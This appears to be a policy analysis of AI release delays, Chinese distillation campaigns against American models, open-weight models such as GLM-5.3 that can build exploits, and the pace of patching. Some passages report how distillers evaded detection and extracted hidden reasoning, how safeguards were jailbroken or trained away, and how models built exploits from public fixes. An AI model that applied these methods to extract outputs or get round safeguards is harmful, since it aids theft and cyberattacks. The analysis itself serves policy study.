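Distillation lets a follower skip much of the trial and error in training a model. Developers first train a language model to imitate text, mostly from the internet. They then rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can instead train on the finished solutions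 from the leader's model. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, adds that the follower can target a particular skill by choosing what to ask that model.

Rivals can also learn methods without copying a model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Soon after OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other laboratories had their own. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and once they know that something is possible, they have good reason to work on it.

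Training materials also get cheaper over time. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises). Vendors often sell the same products more widely some months later, for far less. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example of two otherwise identical laboratories, the one that waits pays a tenth of the price for the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere.

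The last channel is the theft of research secrets or model weights. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) groups theft and distillation as parts of one coordinated Chinese campaign. But they affect a restriction very differently, because a developer that distils a model still has to train its own, while one that steals the weights has the finished model at once.

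Holding back a finished model probably interrupts distillation more than anything else:

| Channel | If the leader delays release | If the leader slows development |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Rivals can query only older models | Rivals can query only older models, and the next one arrives later |
| Published methods and gossip | Continue unless researchers also keep quiet | Slow down, because there are fewer new methods |
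| Cheaper data and environments | Continue, because the leader still buys them | Probably slow down |
| Theft | Continues, with an unreleased model as the target | Continues, but thieves find less that is new |

### What a delay does to the lead

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a rival normally matches the leader's public models *L* months after their release. The leader now holds a finished model back for *D* months, and the rival loses a share *s* of that time because it has less to learn from. The leader releases at month *D* instead of month 0, and the rival catches up at month *L* + *sD* instead of month *L*. The remaining public lead is:

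*L* + *sD* − *D* = *L* − (1 − *s*)*D*

With a normal lag of seven months, the results are:

| Release delay | Rival loses no time (*s* = 0) | Rival loses half (*s* = 0.5) | Rival loses all of it (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | Rival releases 2 months first | 2.5 months | 7 months |

The leader's researchers have had the model since month 0 and can use it to build the next one, so their private lead over the rival is *L* + *sD*, which never falls below seven months in this example. A six-month delay would lengthen it to 10 months if it also set the rival back by half that time. This holds only if the leader's own staff can keep using the model. The leaked terms of the federal review would limit that use.

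Pacing removes that protection. A company that delays its research by six months doesn't have the better model during those months, even privately, so the formula for its public lead also applies to its private lead. The rival narrows the gap in the technology itself unless it also slows down.

The share *s* matters for safety as well as competition. The rival's version arrives *sD* months later than it otherwise would. If *s* is zero, withholding a model at home does not postpone an open-weight equivalent from abroad. If *s* is one half, a six-month delay gives all defenders worldwide, including those outside any gated programme, three extra months.

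### What copying is worth to Chinese developers

The most cited estimate of how much Chinese companies depend on distillation comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the seven-month average in Epoch's data. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risks, says distillation's effect is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

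Those figures imply a conversion rate. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the computing advantage is worth 3.25 months. For an advantage of *R* to one, the expected lead in months is:

3.25 × log₂ *R*

The answer therefore depends heavily on *R*, and other estimates of *R* are a good deal lower. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to one. Parrack's estimates were nine to one for the two countries and 3.5 to one for a leading laboratory in each. At IFP's own conversion rate, they give quite different results:

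| Assumed American advantage | Expected lead from computing power | Left for distillation to explain, if the real lead is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (IFP) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack, countries) | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 5.3 to 1 (Federal Reserve) | 7.8 months | 1.3 months |
| 3.5 to 1 (Parrack, laboratories) | 5.9 months | Nothing |

These ratios measure different things at different dates, and IFP's has the advantage of including rented machines. Still, the estimate for distillation could be several months too high solely because of how chips were counted.

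The conversion rate from computing power to time is uncertain too. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls. One method has it halving every two months, another every 2.9 months. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would need four halvings, or eight to 12 months, to match the leader's current capability without more chips. That leaves about 1.5 to five months for distillation. But the models in such a sample may themselves have gained from distillation, in which case the method counts some copying as ordinary progress and understates distillation's share.

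IFP calibrated its figure on experiments such as those in which DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to teach smaller models. Hindustan Times describes one case in which 800,000 examples from a powerful DeepSeek model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The effect is large, but DeepSeek was training a weak model on the output of a model it owned, with all of the reasoning visible. A company trying to improve its flagship with Claude's answers starts with a much stronger model and sees much less of Claude's reasoning.

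ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is not the only way followers gain. It also rejects the main alternative explanation, that Chinese laboratories are more efficient. Laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find better algorithms faster, and Chinese inventions also spread to American companies.

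Others give Chinese developers more credit. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories had made genuine innovations. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that data from frontier models is an excellent way to start training a reasoning model, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* points out that most distillation is fairly mundane work, such as using a model to clean up and refine existing data. Many different models could do much of this work.

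Nobody outside the Chinese companies can say for certain how far losing access to every American model would set them back, but the estimates support a delay of anywhere from a month or two to somewhat more than half a year. Even the longest delay implies that they would keep advancing, but from further behind.

### ChinaTalk's two kinds of slowdown

ChinaTalk's December analysis concluded from these numbers that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead more easily than people commonly assume, and so could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

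In one ChinaTalk scenario, development is slowed by limiting what companies use to build models, such as their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. By IFP's conversion rate, if American laboratories gave up half their computing power, a 16-to-one advantage would fall to eight to one and the expected lead would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still let rivals recover 6.5 months, the actual lead would eventually halve, from 6.5 months to a little over three. Giving up three-quarters of their computing power would eliminate the actual lead. Part of the lead would therefore survive moderate cuts, provided that the American advantage really is as large as 16 to one.

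In the other scenario, American companies wait longer before releasing their models to the public. ChinaTalk reasons that if following the leader saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The balance then hardly changes, and the true gap might even widen. In the formula, *s* is close to one.

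IFP's figure is an estimate of how far copying moves Chinese developers forward in total, so it does not show that they would lose a month for every month without a new American release. They could keep learning from older public models for a while, especially in areas where they have not yet caught up with those models, and the other channels would stay open.

However, if IFP is right that a complete and permanent end to distillation would set Chinese developers back 6.5 months, a release delay that interrupts only distillation cannot set them back further. For a six-month delay, *s* could still be anywhere from zero to one. For a 12-month delay, *s* cannot exceed about 0.54, and a seven-month public lead would shrink to 1.5 months at best. Delays of a few months might therefore reduce the public lead only slightly, while very long ones would eliminate it even on favourable assumptions.

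The number of companies that hold back matters as much as the length of the delay. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public from February to June, but other strong American models remained on sale. By mid-2026, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). When one company withholds one model, rivals can learn from the next best, so *s* is probably small. ChinaTalk's result holds only if all the leading American laboratories wait, which would require a law or an agreement among them.

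Some people want release delays because delays would deny rivals something to copy. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes that the Defense Department arrange staggered releases with developers, so that the military has exclusive use of a breakthrough before adversaries can distil it. This would work only as long as no competing company released an equivalent.

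### Whether a follower can take the lead

A rival that depends on the leader might catch up and then have nobody to follow. Hindustan Times compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Some Chinese executives share this worry. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling any outside company's models. One reported reason was fear of the White House. Another, as paraphrased by a Chinese outlet, was that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

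His decision supports the idea that followers do not easily become leaders, but it also shows a weakness in the water-skier comparison. A company that expects to lose access to American models has a reason to build its own reinforcement-learning systems, and ByteDance is already preparing to do without outside models. A long American delay would give ByteDance's competitors the same reason. The first delay might therefore slow Chinese developers considerably and later delays much less, because *s* falls with practice.

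### The distillation campaigns

American companies and agencies made increasingly serious accusations against Chinese AI developers during 2026. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software by itself. By September, Anthropic was attributing nearly 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers, including 151 million to Alibaba. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

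The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They described a grey market of "transfer stations", services that resell access to American models and hide customers' locations.

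These sources provide much better evidence that the copying was extensive than of how much it helped. A count of exchanges does not show which ones were used in training or what they added, and the companies that publish the counts want protection from cheaper competitors. Most independent estimates also do not support a word as strong as "core".

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That claim and the allegations could both be true, since a company can redesign a model and also train it on Claude's answers. Chinese officials defend the practice itself. When American officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, their counterparts called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property,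 but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and other developers do it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own.

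### How well the countermeasures work

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automated classifiers to spot extraction attempts, and check reasoning that customers send back to them. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, so that failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence suggests these steps cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests the company takes them seriously.

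The two percentages may still overstate the protection. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, and OpenAI's testers may be less persistent than a company whose next model depends on the result. Anthropic expects attackers to get around the safeguards. Chinese companies can also buy logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically after training on these reconstructions.

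Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a developer uses Claude to write software, many of the model's actions, such as editing a file or running a test, happen on the developer's own machine, so Anthropic cannot hide them from the customer. A rival can record these actions, run the code to see whether it works, and train on the successes without seeing the model's reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have borrowed most, and come closest to the leaders, in coding. Writing an exploit is also a coding task, so safeguards against copying may be weakest for the ability that led to the 2026 restrictions.

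RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need broader policies. Protecting only two companies' models also leaves rivals with other models to copy. Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy.

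### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The best evidence that losing access slows Chinese developers appeared in late November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One source said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

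The new chip rule arrived at almost the same time, and some accounts run the two causes together. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes Z.ai's postponement to reduced access to chips. But Washington announced the rule on 16 November, it took effect on 19 November, and operators that were already providing the service got 90 days to obtain licences. It can hardly have caused Z.ai to miss a November release for a model that takes months to train. The rule matters for what comes next:

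| | Measures against distillation | Rule of 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anthropic and OpenAI | Commerce Department |
| What Chinese developers lose | Answers and reasoning to train on | Large amounts of rented computing power abroad |
| Stage most affected | Post-training | Pretraining |
| Effect reported by early December | GLM-5.5 late, Moonshot slower | A cancelled Moonshot deal |
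| Effect that sources expect | Slower updates to existing models | GLM-5.5 in early 2027 or later, Kimi K4 around mid-2027 |

Chan told VOA that anti-distillation efforts would have an effect sooner, in updates between flagship models, while limits on remote computing would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs that flagships need. Z.ai's experience does not fully match this account, since the model that the safeguards reportedly delayed is a flagship.

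The rule applies to arrangements above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Guidance from 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February to get permission, which is decided case by case. Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and was looking for capacity in Europe. It expected that losing all overseas computing would lengthen the usual gap between major releases from six months to 12 or more.

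Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months. That would be a real change, but it is a projection. The observable effect so far is that one flagship model is at least a few weeks late. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have made up some of the loss through better design.

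None of this measures *s* directly, because American companies kept releasing models throughout, but it is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers would carry on exactly as before. If hiding the reasoning in American models can delay a Chinese flagship model, withholding the American models altogether should delay it at least as long, provided that every leading company does so.

### Whether chip controls made China self-sufficient

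A rival with plenty of its own chips would need the leader less, so the value of *s* also depends on whether American controls have weakened China or made it more self-reliant. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that three years of increasingly strict controls failed to stop China from narrowing the gap, and may have sped this up by forcing it to build "a cheaper, open, self-sufficient stack". They point out that when Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it, to create demand for Chinese chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”* (2026) similarly finds that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain.

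China has a real incentive to make its own chips, but it is still far from self-sufficient. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. Besides smuggling chips and renting them abroad, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that are normally used for games and design and fall just under the export limits. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips that year. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Kimi K3 needs sophisticated chips, almost all of which are American, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* concludes from this that China is becoming more reliant on American technology.

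The narrowing gap is also poor evidence that the controls backfired, because chips were getting past them and distillation was helping China at the same time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) faulted the government for acting too late but argued that the controls had still slowed China substantially. It added that they constrain a whole industry more than any single training run, which explains how a country short of chips can still produce a few excellent models. Enforcement also seems to matter. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

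Graylin and Rosenwasser may turn out to be right over several years. DeepSeek and Z.ai are already working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software away from Nvidia's. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while the move to domestic hardware could later make China less vulnerable to outside restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, an American release delay will slow Chinese developers less in 2028 than it would today.

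## What happens when open-weight models reach the restricted level

Even if American delays slow other developers, one of them will probably publish the weights of an equivalent model eventually. The best-known early example is GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released smaller versions over the next few months. In August two computer science graduates released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published the largest version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

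The episode showed that one company cannot withhold a model for long if others can afford to rebuild it from published methods. People learned much less about misuse, because machine-written propaganda is hard to detect and count, and anyone who wanted to deceive readers in 2019 could already write the lies by hand. The fact that there was little apparent misuse in the months after November therefore doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm, or whether a much stronger model would have been equally harmless.

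In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Mythos was announced, Nathan Lambert treats the alarm over GPT-2 and GPT-4 as earlier waves that passed. But he considers Mythos a harder case because the weaknesses in the world's software are obvious, whereas much of the fear about GPT-4 was hypothetical.

### What the developer can no longer do

GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview in the summer of 2026. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and limited access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights soon afterwards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3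 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On Epoch's broader cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 is level with closed models that came before Mythos.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer vet users, monitor what they do, recall the model or repair a safeguard that someone has found a way round. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often undo this training easily. Most AI policy assumes that governments can act on the platforms of a small number of companies, as Jack Clark, who co-founded one of them, Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 465*.

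The leading Chinese models had weak safeguards even before their weights were published. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot released the weights, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would also help with exploit development, although it seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

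Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed those tests itself, but the government institutes' results support the same conclusion. They also suggest that releasing these models' weights changed less than releasing the weights of a closely guarded model would. Moonshot gave up the ability to monitor and ban users of Kimi K3 when it released the weights, but it had few working safeguards before then.

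Attackers also pay less. AISI compared costs at the prices the developers advertise:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on a simulated network (100 million tokens) | About $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | About $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

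The $1.19 attack was weaker because DeepSeek's model got less far through the network. On the short tasks, which are a fairer comparison, DeepSeek's model cost about a forty-fifth as much as Claude. The difference was smaller in Vals's network tests in November, for which the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* gives $2 to $3 per attack for DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. At those prices an attacker can afford many failures. The head of Vals adds that defenders have the same incentive to choose open-weight models.

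Lambert argued in April that far fewer people could afford to run a Mythos-sized open-weight model than could download it. He guessed that it would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. This is consistent with AISI's low prices, because a hosting company spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. But a hosting company can also see its customers' requests and cut them off. A criminal who wants to avoid being monitored has to rent or own the machines, or find a host that doesn't check requests.

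That requirement does little to stop a state agency or a large ransomware gang, but it holds back individuals for a while. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, will not run on a laptop. But smaller models are improving. Kumari reports that Anthropic's testers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, to combine two publicly known flaws into a working Chrome exploit, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

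### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

GLM-5.3 was announced just over four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic publishes two sets of figures that help show what defenders did in that time. One covers Glasswing's partners, who search their own code, and the other covers open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself.

The partners' results look impressive but are hard to check. Anthropic wrote in its 22 May update that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic has not said how many of the 10,000 or more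 serious flaws the partners found now have a fix.

For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found. On 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
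| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them and under 2% of everything the models had flagged. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws directly, without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms.

By May, only 75 of 530 serious flaws had been patched. Anthropic reasonably explained that maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that most of that time was left. The 90-day window explains less by November, although many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

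Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, has kept an independent count since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of all those published that year. Garrity found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 patches on the dashboard. The dashboard counts every patch Anthropic knows of, which may explain some of the difference, but neither source reconciles the two numbers.

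The ledger is also the best indication of how far the open-source work had progressed when GLM-5.3 became available. On 8 September, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, and fewer than one finding in ten had reached a maintainer. Over the next two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

About 1,650 ledger entries turned out to be duplicates, nearly all marked as such since September. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Users still get the repair when that happens, but such duplicates also suggest that other people's tools, including those attackers use, can find the same flaws. The sudden increase may partly reflect when Anthropic did the checking, because it updates the ledger in large batches.

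Anthropic has since handed more of the checking to maintainers. In October it launched a scanner that lets them request a search of their code and sort through the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on the first 34 results that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, assessed or began to assess. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. That is a much worse record than the 94% accuracy on Anthropic's dashboard, but curl is a single, unusually well-examined program, and the dashboard's figure covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed.

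Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* said there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it while withholding details. Anthropic has good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but less reason to withhold how many of its partners' flaws have been fixed. Publishing that total would help outsiders judge the programme without helping attackers.

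Repairs can go much faster when the owner of the code makes them. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers in the spring, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and each fix has to go through a chain of reports and replies. More money for maintainers might therefore have improved open-source security more in those four months than a better model did.

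### Why a patch issued is not a patch installed

After a maintainer writes a patch, the fix has to go into a new version, other companies that use the code have to update their products, and then every user has to install the result. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, but Anthropic warns that this does not mean people have widely installed it.

Firefox is close to the best case for fast patching, because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Even so, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that the median fix took 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code into a release. Businesses usually patch much more slowly.

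During that time the fix itself can help attackers, because the change to the code reveals the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build attacks. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. If a victim just loaded a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer.

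The attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. According to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it, and Epoch spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome without success. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

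Epoch's result means that installing patches slowly is more dangerous. A patch protects those who install it, but it also shows an attacker with a model like GLM-5.3 where to find the flaw on machines that haven't been patched. Ideally, defenders would finish installing a fix before attackers have such a model.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of installation. Suppose a patch is ready at the start and, every *h* months, half of the systems that still lack it install it. After *t* months, the share of systems still exposed is:

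2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *h*, the time it takes to patch half of the remaining exposed systems, is two months, about 9% of systems are still exposed after seven months. If *h* is six months, about 45% are. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were only four months apart, and after four months the figures are 25% and 63%. If the patch took three of those months to write, there would be one month left to install it, and 71% or 89% of systems would still be exposed at the end.

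These rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse, because Anthropic's dashboard does not track whether patches are installed. The formula also assumes that everyone patches eventually, which is too optimistic for organisations whose machines no longer get updates.

### Whether attacks rose

In early October Lambert thought the fears about open-weight models were not holding up in their first proper test. In his view GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He thought this would have led to more security incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump.

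A few weeks later, a rush of disclosures revealed critical vulnerabilities in popular software, including the code-hosting platform GitLab. Some people called it Black October. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid a suspected theft of billions of dollars, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of turbulence.

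October's events don't settle the question. A disclosure means that someone found a flaw, and programmes like Glasswing would increase disclosures even if no criminal used AI. Thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before these models existed, and Lambert himself considers the industry a poor indicator. He cites no evidence linking any of the attacks to GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model.

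VulnCheck has the only systematic figure on exploitation. It attributes 442 vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have used two of them. Garrity thinks this suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because attackers should rarely be able to use a flaw that defenders find first and fix in time. The count also leaves out any flaw that attackers found themselves and nobody has reported.

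No catastrophe occurred in roughly the first three months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which is good evidence against predictions of immediate collapse but much weaker evidence against a gradual rise in attacks. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, and criminals need time to adopt new tools. Investigators may also never learn whether an attacker used a privately run model.

Researchers occasionally get lucky and see how a hacker used AI models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how the research group OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The files showed that he often gave vague instructions and let the model work out the rest. Many such finds would provide better evidence on open-weight models, as would measuring whether the time between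 the publication of a fix and the first attack on the flaw it repairs became shorter after August.

### Whether the interval was worth having

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that the hacker in the OALABS case could have done the same with a model on his own computer. Safeguards would not have helped much either. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, because criminal hacking looks much like a legitimate security test unless one knows who is asking and why. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer by spending less effort on export bans and strict guardrails and more on securing networks.

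Uren's example is a stronger argument against the safeguards on public models than against gated access. The hacker used models that anyone could buy, and nobody had checked who he was. A programme like Glasswing tries to do that check. Uren's argument is stronger for the long run, when open-weight models catch up and vetting stops working. But supporters of restriction expect that too, and defenders may still have benefited by then.

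Lambert called the delay of six to 18 months before open-weight developers reproduce a closed model's abilities "a total blessing", but he objects to using Mythos as an argument against open-weight models in general. He argues that if one country banned them, others would build them and the country with the ban would lose its influence over the technology. He would rather measure specific cyber abilities and, if necessary, regulate those.

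His claim that an open-weight Mythos would have been fine in April is harder to defend. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, the makers of browsers, operating systems and network equipment had spent months fixing flaws with Mythos's help, so the calm in September doesn't show that April would have been calm. The small number of open-source patches is a reason to doubt that Glasswing contributed much to that calm, but the partners' own fixes, which outsiders can't count, might have made a bigger difference.

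Supporters of the restrictions see the interval as the whole benefit. AISI calls it "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, made a similar case to a House subcommittee on 4 June. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes giving defenders advanced capabilities first as one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks.

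Meserole was most worried about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward was not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort. Few of these operators had access to Glasswing, so they probably benefited least from the four months of restriction, despite needing help the most.

Some opponents of restriction also worry about open-weight models. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, calls for a debate that goes beyond keeping frontier models from attackers. He worries that open-weight models will let criminals search for new security flaws unobserved and run long, convincing scams with little human supervision. The first worry is in some tension with his earlier argument that attackers were not short of new flaws, though a better supply could still make their work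 faster and cheaper.

### When defenders have a stronger model

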